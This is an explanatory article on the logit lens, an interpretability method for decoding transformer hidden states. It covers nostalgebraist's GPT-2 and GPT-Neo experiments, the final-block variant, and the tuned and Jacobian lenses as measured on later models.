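# The logit lens beyond GPT-2: nostalgebraist's 2021 follow-up and its variants

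## The logit lens and why it worked on GPT-2

The logit lens is a method for getting provisional next-word predictions from the earlier layers of a language model. The model works out its prediction over many successive layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into words. The lens applies the same conversion to the earlier layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. On OpenAI's GPT-2, the provisional predictions made sense and moved steadily towards the final one. In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models in a notebook of runnable code, and it mostly failed on one family, GPT-Neo.

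### How GPT-2 turns text into a prediction

GPT-2 takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who presented the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built this vocabulary from the 256 possible bytes and frequent sequences of bytes, so a common word is usually one token and a rarer word is several. At every position in a text, the model outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

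In between, the model works with vectors. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 768 in the smallest. In the largest version, this vector then passes through 48 blocks, also called layers. Each block has an attention sub-block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (or feed-forward) sub-block, which works on each position separately. The vector for a position after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

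A block does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the update is

```
h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)
```

where h_l is the hidden state at layer l and F_l(h_l) is whatever the block computes from it. (The attention sub-block also draws on the hidden states at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. The last hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all 48 blocks.

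To turn that last hidden state into a prediction, the model first applies layer normalisation. This shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have mean zero and a standard size, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then produces one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A token gets a high logit when the normalised vector points in roughly that token's direction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

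In GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix, an arrangement called weight tying. One reader of the 2020 post doubted this because a popular reimplementation gives the two matrices different names. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed to OpenAI's original code, which uses the same variable for both.

### The lens itself

Starting from any layer l, the rest of the model's computation is

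```
logits = LayerNorm[ h_l + (all updates from later blocks) ] W_U
```

and the logit lens drops the part in parentheses:

```
LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[ h_l ] W_U
```

As Belrose and colleagues put it, the lens sets the later blocks' updates to zero, and it gives the output the model would then have produced. It has no parameters of its own, so it needs no training. After the last block, no updates remain to drop, so the lens gives the model's actual output. The 2020 plots departed slightly from the formula by taking the vectors after the normalising step but before the learned factors. A commenter on the post later pointed out that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had used essentially the same technique some months earlier on BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. On BERT, the technique mostly recovers the input sentence.

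### What the 2020 plots showed

The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a 20-token passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The author decoded every other layer and looked at the results in three ways.

The simplest view prints each layer's top guess. After "GPT-3, an", the top guesses in the intermediate layers were "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", they were "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive", the correct continuation. After "model with 175", they were "million" and finally a comma, although the real text has "billion". The last case shows that the intermediate guesses converge to the model's own output, even when that output is wrong.

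A layer's top guess doesn't show how close other tokens came to ranking first, so the author also plotted where the model's final top guess ranked among all 50,257 tokens at each layer. In most cases, that token already ranked near the top by the middle of the network, even where another token still ranked above it.

The third view compares whole distributions by KL divergence. For a final distribution p and a layer's distribution q, this is

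```
KL(p || q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

which is zero when the two agree and grows as q gives low probability to tokens that p favours. Leaving aside a large jump at the very first block, the divergence from the final output fell fairly smoothly with depth.

Nostalgebraist described a usual progression in these plots. The earliest layers sometimes decode to nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers produce shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. Some positions skip a phase.

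All of this evidence consists of plots of passages that the author chose. The post gives no average over a large body of text and no count of how many positions follow the progression. It included a notebook where readers could try their own passages, which offers some protection against unrepresentative examples but doesn't replace a measurement.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran passages of English Wikipedia through four models, including the largest GPT-2, and recorded the top prediction at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. GPT-2 showed a similar trend. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early predictions.

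This supports the "shallow, then better" account, but it is weaker evidence about the raw logit lens because Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, a variant that applies a trained correction to each layer before decoding. The correction is trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible, so when a hidden state carries little usable information, it does best by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens to check that their results reflected what the early layers contain. The raw lens isn't trained to default to common words, which may be why it sometimes produces "Garland" where a tuned lens would produce a preposition.

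One of the 2020 examples shows a limit of the method on GPT-2 itself. The passage uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicts the second "plasma". Under the lens, however, the word ranks poorly through nearly the whole network and rises to the top only in the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the phrase had already appeared in the input. The model must have kept some representation of "plasma" to copy from, but the lens did not show it as a prediction until the end. In another example, a text repeats itself many times, and the lens showed no sign of the pattern in the lower half of the network even after several repetitions. So a word's absence from a layer's top guesses is poor evidence that the model lacks the information at that layer. nostalgebraist acknowledged this limit in naming the method, calling it a lens because it extracts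 some, but not all, of what the hidden states contain.

### Why it could have failed

A language model's intermediate vectors don't have to make sense under the final unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist argued this by describing a second model that holds a rotated copy of each of GPT-2's hidden states, with a different rotation at every layer. Each block of the new model undoes the previous rotation, does what GPT-2's block would have done, then applies the next rotation. If the final hidden state is left unrotated, the two models give identical outputs on every text, yet the lens that works on GPT-2 produces garbage on the second model. For example, if "dog" points east and "cat" points north in two dimensions, a quarter turn counterclockwise makes a hidden state that means "dog" decode as "cat".

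The rotations are a problem for the lens because they differ between layers, so the coordinates change partway through the model. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, does not change the model's behaviour (they set layer normalisation aside). Such a rotation would not affect the lens's output either, because the unembedding matrix would rotate with everything else.

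So why did GPT-2 not end up like the second model? The author's explanation has two parts.

The first is the residual connection, the "h_l +" in the update formula. A block that outputs zero leaves the hidden state unchanged. To rotate the hidden state into new coordinates, a block would have to add the rotated vector and subtract the original, which is extra work with no benefit unless there is some reason to switch. Residual connections therefore tend to keep the same coordinates throughout the model.

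The second part is weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Squaring penalizes one large change more than many small ones. If a computation needs a total change of size 1, doing it in a single block gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while spreading it evenly over 48 blocks gives 48 × (1/48)², or about 0.02. On this account, training favours models that turn input into output a little at a time. The arithmetic makes the simplifying assumption that the size of a block's update tracks the size of its weights. The 2020 post doesn't test this explanation experimentally, and models on which the lens fails are the natural place to do so.

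There is some independent support for the residual half. Belrose and colleagues reproduce an argument, first made for image classifiers, that residual connections encourage each layer to improve the prediction. Write Loss(h) for the error one gets by decoding a hidden state h directly with the model's final classifier. If the updates are small, then

```
Loss(h_final) ≈ Loss(h_i) + sum over later blocks j of  F_j(h_j) · gradient of Loss at h_j
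```

and training can lower the left side by making each term of the sum negative, meaning that each block moves the hidden state in a direction that reduces the error. They checked this on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, which is far more than chance would produce in a space with millions of dimensions but still leaves most of each update pointing somewhere else. The argument also holds only to first order, and residual connections do not by themselves keep the updates small. GPT-Neo has residual connections too.

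### The missing input

As nostalgebraist acknowledged, the explanation does not account for how abruptly the input disappears. Because GPT-2 ties its weights, decoding the untouched embedding gives back roughly the input token. If the model changes its vectors gradually, early layers should still look mostly like the input and late layers like the output, with a slow transition in the middle. In the plots, the input vanished after the first block, and from then on every layer looked more like the final output than like the input token. Neither residual connections nor weight decay explains this jump, and weight decay should, if anything, have the opposite effect. "Maybe there is some math fact I'm missing here," nostalgebraist wrote.

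As one possible explanation, the post suggests that the model might store "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", which would preserve the input in another form. The author did not find this convincing, because layers do not share weights, so each would have to memorise the translation separately. The earliest guesses should also look like naive continuations of a single word, but they are nonsense just as often.

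A commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding reflects only one word, and the first block is where the rest of the text first comes in. The algebra gives this some support. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path from embedding to unembedding can only express which token tends to follow which. With tied weights it mostly can't do even that, because (normalisation aside) the score for "Obama" after "Barack" must equal the score for "Barack" after "Obama". An embedding left in place mainly predicts that the current word will repeat, which is usually wrong. That explains why removing the embedding would help, but not obviously why this would happen in the first block rather than the thirtieth. The first block does seem to be special in at least one other model. When Belrose and colleagues disabled the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only disabling the first did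 serious damage.

The input also disappears less completely than it first seemed to. In an addendum prompted by two commenters, nostalgebraist conceded that KL divergence is not a distance, so it was misleading to describe the distribution as "jumping" away from the input and then moving smoothly to the output. Measured from the input instead of the output, the change at the first block is still fast but far smaller. Input tokens often keep a rank in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. How well they are preserved depends on context, and three commas in the same passage behaved quite differently. The first "plasma" in the plasma passage was preserved strikingly well at its own position, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. This guess fits poorly with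 "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract, which the model preserved much less even though they were also appearing for the first time in the passage.

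## What the 2021 notebook tested and found

If residual connections and weight decay are enough to make the logit lens work, it should also work on other transformers trained in roughly the same way as GPT-2. On 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* announcing a second notebook, "logit lens on non-gpt2 models + extensions". In this notebook, nostalgebraist tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and examined the attention and MLP sub-blocks separately. nostalgebraist also tried a modified decoder that, according to the note, "dramatically helps with interpreting some models".

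### The test models

GPT-Neo is a family of language models from EleutherAI, a research collective that wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Outsiders could not use the lens on GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its weights. According to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about*, EleutherAI released versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on 22 March 2021, eight weeks before nostalgebraist's note. The larger model is about 1.7 times the size of the largest GPT-2.

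EleutherAI's model card for *GPT-Neo 1.3B* describes the design as a replication of the GPT-3 architecture, which is itself close to GPT-2's. One difference, noted in Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation, is that every other layer uses local attention, so a position in those layers draws only on nearby earlier positions. GPT-Neo was also trained on different text, a collection of 22 smaller datasets called the Pile, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version was trained on 380 billion tokens of it. The smallest GPT-Neo has 125 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, so size would not explain the difference if the lens works on one and not the other.

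CTRL is an older Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters, which made it the largest publicly released language model at the time, according to *CTRL* (2019). Its training texts were labeled with control codes, which indicate things like a text's domain, the entities in it or the task to perform. Users steer the model by including a code with the prompt. nostalgebraist's note gives no separate result for CTRL, and the later discussions of the notebook concern GPT-Neo.

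The larger models were hard to run in 2021. GPT-Neo-2.7B takes up about 11 GB at four bytes per parameter, and an ordinary session on Google Colab, which hosts the notebook, had about 12 GB of memory. nostalgebraist's package *transformer-utils* loads a model of this size within that limit and runs it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. It can also plot the logit lens for any passage, so readers could repeat the test on their own text.

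### GPT-Neo under the plain lens

Aryaman Arora described the GPT-Neo result in a 2022 LessWrong thread, collected in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*. According to Arora, the lens gives fairly readable output on GPT-2 at various sizes, but on GPT-Neo it gives extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It works somewhat better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where some layers are partly interpretable, but the output is still poor.

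This is worse than the occasional "Garland" in GPT-2's earliest layers. In the small GPT-Neo, the hidden state still decodes to nonsense at the input of the final block, just one block before the model produces a good prediction. The plain lens would give nonsense there whether the final block works out most of the prediction itself or only puts a nearly finished prediction into the form that the unembedding matrix needs.

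Sub-block readings can help to locate such a change within a block. A block in GPT-2 or GPT-Neo works in two steps:

```
h_mid   = h_l   + Attention(h_l)
h_(l+1) = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)
```

One option is to decode h_mid, the running sum halfway through the block. Another is to decode only what a sub-block adds, Attention(h_l) or MLP(h_mid). nostalgebraist's note describes the notebook as "exploring the contributions" of the sub-blocks, which fits either option. Later work has used both. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, decodes the running sum just before attention and just before the MLP to find where a model suppresses the correct answer. The LessWrong post *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* decodes the output of each sub-block before and after it is added to the residual stream.

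The choice matters because the lens rescales every vector to a standard size before decoding it. Take a toy model with two-dimensional hidden states, where token A scores along (1, 0) and token B along (0, 1). Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0) and attention adds (0, 0.1). The sum still decodes as A, almost unchanged. But attention's output, decoded on its own, gives B as strongly as the hidden state gives A. A striking token in a sub-block reading can therefore come from an update too small to matter.

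### Keeping the last block

The changed decoder keeps the model's last block. Belrose and colleagues, who describe it as an attempt to make the lens work better on GPT-Neo, give the formula as

```
LogitLens_ext(h_l) = LayerNorm[ h_l + F_L(h_l) ] W_U
```

where F_L(h_l) is what the last block adds when it receives the hidden state from layer l directly. Unlike the plain lens, this final-block variant skips only the blocks between layer l and the last one. It still needs no training.

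The formula leaves out the other positions in the text, but the last block needs them because it contains attention. Decoding the tenth token of a passage at layer 6 also requires the layer-6 hidden states of the first nine. Attention compares the tenth hidden state with the others and brings in information from the ones it weights most heavily. The MLP then processes the result, and the rest of the decoding is the same as in the plain lens.

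This makes a readable guess harder to interpret. The plain lens decodes one vector at a time, so two readings can differ only if their vectors differ. With the variant, attention may have added information from elsewhere in the passage. In the "plasma" example on GPT-2, the repeated word rose to the top only in the last few layers. If the last block's attention does some of the copying in such a case, the variant could show "plasma" much earlier, before the hidden state at that position contains anything about plasma.

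An invented example shows how the last block can help. It uses the same two tokens as before, without normalisation, and its last block always subtracts (0, 5). If the input to that block is (1, 5), the plain lens gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 5, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. After the subtraction, the hidden state is (1, 0) and A's probability is 73%. The model therefore predicts A, although the plain lens gives B the higher probability just before the last block. Suppose also that an earlier hidden state is (1, 9), and that a block between it and the last block subtracts (0, 4).

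| Hidden state | A under the plain lens | A under the final-block variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier layer: (1, 9) | 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Input to the last block: (1, 5) | 1.8% | 73% |

Both hidden states have the same first coordinate, which makes the model choose A in the end, but a large component along B hides it. (In GPT-Neo, a large constant offset in the embeddings is one candidate for such a component.) The last block removes enough of the B component from its usual input to make A the top guess, but too little from the earlier hidden state. The variant therefore raises A's probability at the earlier state more than a hundredfold, but still gives B as the top guess.

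Applying the variant to the last block's input repeats the model's own computation, with the same block, normalisation and matrix, so the two will agree on any model and any text. Only the readings from earlier layers, not the 73% in the table, can therefore count as evidence that the variant works.

At those earlier layers, though, the last block receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A real block adds a vector that depends on its input, rather than subtracting a constant, and training shaped that response only for the hidden states that normally reach the end of the network. Earlier hidden states may differ from these in direction, length or both. Attention normalises its input first, so the vector it adds depends on the hidden state's direction but not its length. If an early hidden state is much shorter than the last block's usual input, the block's addition can be much larger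 than the hidden state itself, and the reading then reflects mostly the block.

Some later methods keep even more of the model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies Huginn, a model that runs some of its blocks repeatedly and then passes the result through two final blocks, called the coda. The paper decodes hidden states both with the plain lens and through the coda to test whether the more powerful decoder gives more faithful results. *DecoderLens* (2023) deals with models with separate networks for reading the input and writing the output. No residual stream connects the two, so the plain lens can't decode the first network's hidden states. The method instead runs them through the whole second network, which produces complete output texts.

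A decoder that keeps more of the model reveals less about how the prediction develops. If it kept every block after layer l, it would reveal nothing, because the result at every layer would be the model's normal output. A decoder with one block is much closer to the plain lens than to that extreme, but one block can still change the output a lot, especially in a model where the last block seems unusually important.

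### How well the variant works on GPT-Neo

Opinions differ on how well the variant works. In the note, nostalgebraist reports a dramatic improvement on some models but doesn't name them. Replying to Arora in the 2022 thread, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda summarized the notebook's claim as being that the lens fails on GPT-Neo but "does work if you include the final block", and thought this made sense. Belrose and colleagues call the variant "only partially successful".

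Nanda was describing the notebook's claim, so this comment isn't a second test. Belrose and colleagues do provide an example, a plot of GPT-Neo-2.7B's top predictions on an excerpt from the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*. They report that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. The caption calls the method the "logit lens", but the text presents the plot as an example of the variant's results, so the earlier layers seem to be unreadable even when the lens includes the last block.

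These verdicts can be reconciled. If the plain lens gave sensible tokens only at the very end of a model and the variant gave them throughout the last third, the variant would be a dramatic improvement but would still leave most of the network unreadable. Whether the variant "works" depends on what one wants from it. The lens was interesting on GPT-2 because it showed a guess taking shape from early on, and the variant doesn't show that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, at least for this passage. "Partially successful" seems the better-supported description, since it comes with a named model and a visible example. Belrose and colleagues' measurements of the lens's average bias on the same model, which also keep the last block, also support that description.

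But their plot doesn't show how much the last block helped, because it compares the variant with the tuned lens and has no panel for the plain lens. Arora reported that the larger GPT-Neo models had some partly readable layers even without the last block, so the block may have contributed little to some of the readable layers in the plot. The plot also isn't enough to tell what happens in the 125-million-parameter model, where the plain lens did worst.

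Most of this evidence comes from people looking at plots, which is probably good enough for a failure as large as the one on the small GPT-Neo. The lens gives recognisable guesses on a variety of GPT-2 passages, so a few ordinary passages with junk at every layer are enough to show that GPT-Neo behaves differently. Specific, sensible guesses are also informative, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a guess like "oregressive" is unlikely to appear after "aut" by luck.

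Common words are weaker evidence because a word like "the" fits in many places, and the last block might produce it by default when its input carries little information. One could check for this by giving the block hidden states from an unrelated passage, or the average hidden state for that layer. If the guesses look just as sensible as before, they come from the block and not from the original hidden states.

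Looking at plots is much less useful for finer comparisons, because a few passages can't show how often the variant beats the plain lens, or by how much. "Interpretable" also has no fixed threshold, so two people could look at the same plot and disagree by several layers about where the readable part starts. The same difficulty arises in *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models represent different scripts. It warns that the lens can be poorly calibrated in early layers and limits its analysis to the last ten, where romanized pieces of words are visible in examples. It treats these tokens as a sign that the information can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. Restricting the layers is a sensible precaution, but it means choosing them partly because they look readable.

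The same caution applies to the GPT-Neo-2.7B plot. A readable prediction at layer 21 shows, at most, that the hidden states there contain enough information for the last block to produce it. The prediction might already be present in a form that the unembedding matrix can't use, or the last block might be computing it from a much rougher representation. An unreadable prediction at an earlier layer doesn't mean the information is missing, since the tuned lens gives interpretable predictions for the same passage before layer 21.

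## Later measurements on GPT-Neo and other models

Belrose and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how well the logit lens works in a 2023 paper, revised in 2025, that introduced the tuned lens. They used 16.4 million tokens of held-out text per model to test it on models including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Meta's OPT, the multilingual model BLOOM, and Pythia, a later EleutherAI family.

### Perplexity by layer

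Their main measure is perplexity, which depends on how much probability a prediction gives to the token that actually comes next:

```
perplexity = 2^( average over positions of -log2 p(actual next token) )
```

If a lens gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at another, the exponent is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the perplexity is 4, the same as guessing evenly among four tokens. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's entire vocabulary gives a perplexity of 50,257, and a lens that puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens can have a higher one.

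Belrose and colleagues found that the plain lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo and BLOOM, its perplexity was so high that they thought it ruled out using an existing lens-based technique for studying how models react to misleading examples.

The GPT-Neo results are not fully comparable with the others, because the decoder kept the model's last block for GPT-Neo but left it out for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. The GPT-Neo results therefore describe the final-block variant, and they were still poor. The paper gives no average for the plain lens on GPT-Neo, so the evidence that the plain lens fails on that model is still the 2021 notebook and the reports of people who looked at its plots.

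The lens also failed on BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT. In more than half the layers, its top guess was often the input token, the one the model had just read. A plot for BLOOM-560M shows the lens giving that token very high probability at many layers and positions. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token disappears from the top guesses after the first block. In the small GPT-Neo, the guesses are unlikely tokens with no obvious relation to the text, so the two failures may need different explanations.

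### Average bias

A lens can also make the same mistake everywhere, for example by giving some rare token too much probability whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over all positions in the data, did the same for the lens, and compared the two averages:

```
bias at layer l = KL( average model output || average lens output at layer l )
```

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers and persisted until the very end of the network. These figures are also for the final-block variant. A bias of 4 bits means the lens typically gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. By comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, is only 0.0068 bits.

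The bias sets a minimum for the lens's overall error. The KL divergence between two averages can't exceed the average divergence at individual positions, so the variant's predictions must differ from GPT-Neo-2.7B's by at least 4 to 5 bits on average at those layers. A low bias doesn't guarantee a good lens, though. A lens that gave the model's average word frequencies at every position would have no bias, but its output would contain no information about the text.

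Belrose and colleagues also argue that a biased lens's outputs can't be read as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. Rational beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction, but later layers predictably raise the probabilities of tokens that the lens underrates.

### The tuned lens

An error that is the same at every position should be fairly easy to correct. The plain lens replaces everything that later blocks add with zero, but those additions may not average out to zero. If they always include some fixed vector, the unembedding matrix normally receives an input containing that vector, and the lens leaves it out. The first step towards the tuned lens is therefore to add a learned constant vector b_l at each layer:

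```
LogitLens( h_l + b_l )
```

A constant can't help if different layers represent the same information along different directions. The second step adds a learned matrix A_l, which translates from the coordinates of layer l to those of the final layer:

```
TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens( A_l h_l + b_l )
```

For example, A_l could undo the rotation at layer l in nostalgebraist's rotated copy of GPT-2, and the lens would then work as well as it does on the original. In the largest GPT-2, each A_l has about 2.6 million entries. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would require about 80 million entries per matrix.

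Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and then adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise

```
average of KL( model's final output || TunedLens_l(h_l) )
```

while the language model stays fixed. The target is the model's own output, not the actual next token. A probe trained on the actual text might learn things about language that the model doesn't know, but this objective gives it no reason to.

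Belrose and colleagues compared this correction with nostalgebraist's on BLOOM-560M, testing the plain and tuned lenses each with and without the last block. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity in both cases, so training the map corrects something that keeping the last block does not. The paper combines the two changes for GPT-Neo.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the final-block variant and gave interpretable predictions at earlier layers. Both decoders kept the last block, so that block alone can't explain the difference. The tuned lens's trained map can shift, stretch and rotate a hidden state, but it applies the same operation to every input. The information it recovered must therefore already have been in the hidden states, in a form the rest of the decoder couldn't use directly.

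Low perplexity alone would be weaker evidence for this, because a constant can lower perplexity just by favouring common words. Such words dominate the tuned lens's early predictions. With the plain lens, Gupta and colleagues found mostly rare tokens instead, probably because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them.

An experiment with misleading prompts gives better evidence. Halawi and colleagues had found that when the worked examples in a prompt have wrong answers, predictions from intermediate layers are often more accurate than those from the last layer. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM-560M and the two larger GPT-Neo models. On a sentence-comparison task, accuracy peaked in an early layer at around 0.40 to 0.45, then fell to chance at the last layer. The effect is modest, but adding the same constant for every question couldn't produce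 it. Training the lens to imitate the final output also shouldn't make it more accurate than that output.

### Whether the model uses what the tuned lens finds

A trained probe can predict the next word from a pattern that correlates with that word but that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing hidden states and checking whether the lens and the model responded the same way.

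In the first test, they looked for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output. They erased a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to the average value, then measured how much the output changed. After finding the direction with the largest effect, they repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They then erased the same directions in the model itself and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

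The second test checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's changed in the same way, not just by how much. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most important directions with components from another text. Agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the plain lens at every layer, and it increased with depth.

These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that Pythia uses, but they apply to GPT-Neo only by analogy. Unlike the Pythia lenses, the GPT-Neo lens kept the last block, so its output depends on an extra step that these experiments did not cover.

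### The Jacobian lens

Another drawback of training a lens to match the final output is that, if the model works out an answer in several steps, the lens may show the likely answer early and hide the steps. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens as an alternative in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

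The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the hidden state at position t would affect the final hidden states at that position and later ones. For each pair of positions, these effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

```
J_l = average over prompts, t and t' >= t of  d h_final(t') / d h_l(t)

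JacobianLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[ J_l h_l ] W_U
```

If J_l is the identity matrix, J_l h_l equals h_l and the formula becomes the plain lens. The identity is a natural starting point because, in the residual stream, the final hidden state at a single position is h_l plus the later updates. Its derivative with respect to h_l is therefore the identity plus the derivative of those updates. If small changes in h_l didn't affect the updates, only the identity would remain. The Jacobian lens adds the updates' average response to such changes, which the plain lens leaves out.

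Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term. Anything that later blocks add regardless of their input has a derivative of zero, so it doesn't appear in J_l. In the invented two-token model from the discussion of the final-block variant, one later block always subtracts (0, 4) and the last always subtracts (0, 5), so J_l is the identity. The table gives the probability of token A, which is 73% in the model's own output.

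| Decoder | Earlier layer: (1, 9) | Input to the last block: (1, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lens | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Final-block variant | 4.7% | 73% |
| Jacobian lens | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Tuned lens, perfectly trained | 73% | 73% |

If a constant offset causes much of the trouble on GPT-Neo, the Jacobian lens would therefore do little to remove it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The plain lens showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it showed only uninterpretable fragments. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. Across six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate concepts and the tuned lens the fewest. The plain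 lens came fairly close to the Jacobian lens on two of the sets.

The ranking was different when they measured agreement with the model's next-token output. The tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the plain lens through most of the network. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the plain lens came almost entirely from the constant it adds, which is the same for every input. A good early-layer score for the tuned lens may therefore show very little about the hidden state.

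### A test on GPT-2

A 2026 LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, compares the Jacobian and plain lenses on GPT-2 small and medium by measuring where each lens ranks the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The plain lens ranked that token closer to the top at all 11 layers tested on the small model and at 22 of 23 on the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two ranks were 221 and 220. On the small model, the token's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer with the plain lens, but in the thousands in early layers with the Jacobian lens.

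The author describes the work as a beginner's project and initially fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original paper. Refitting it on 150 didn't change the result. The small sample may not matter much, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough for their lens to beat the others on Claude, and *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a Gemma lens fitted on 100. Other fitting choices had a large effect. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, although the lens still lost at every layer.

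The ranks also partly reflect how common the tokens are. Both lenses end by adding a constant to each token's score. Each token has its own constant, which is the same in both lenses and tends to be higher for frequent tokens (a correlation of 0.66 with log frequency). Removing these constants worsened the plain lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. The Jacobian lens got worse too, so the plain lens still ranked better, but much of its apparent success at layer 0 came from favouring common words. In another test, the author kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian matrix's entries, and this version did better than the plain lens at 7 of 11 layers. It did so by predicting commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts.

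Despite the post's title, its main result agrees with the original paper, which also found the Jacobian lens worse than the plain lens at predicting the next token. A second test is more of a challenge to the paper, because the plain lens also did better on tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens might be expected to have an advantage. But the post doesn't test whether the lenses recover intermediate concepts, which is the main use that Gurnee and colleagues propose.

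### Newer model families

On newer open models, the plain lens works mostly in the later layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested it on prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and measured how often its top prediction was correct. On Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was zero through the first 70 to 80% of the layers, then rose sharply. Tuned lenses, which Billa trained on three models, detected the answers two to five layers earlier.

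Some of the last-layer results look wrong. On one Qwen model, the plain lens's accuracy on geography questions fell to 0.2% at the last layer, where the lens should reproduce the model's own output. Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch in normalisation, and an error in how the code handles the last hidden state seems likely. Such an error wouldn't explain the zeros at earlier layers.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found similarly late convergence when comparing whole distributions. They tested four Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 yes-or-no questions. In each model, the plain lens came within 0.1 nats of the final output only in the last one to three layers.

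Both measures are stricter than nostalgebraist's rank plots, where the final token could rank near the top for many layers before reaching first place. Neither result therefore shows that the lens works worse on these models than on GPT-2.

The Jacobian lens can make earlier layers readable in these families. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The plain lens shows "spider" after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21. This is a single prompt, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

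Chlenski and colleagues also measured how closely different models agree at each depth. Replacing the plain lens with tuned lenses made no significant difference, but they call this check exploratory because it used 100 prompts and one training run per lens.

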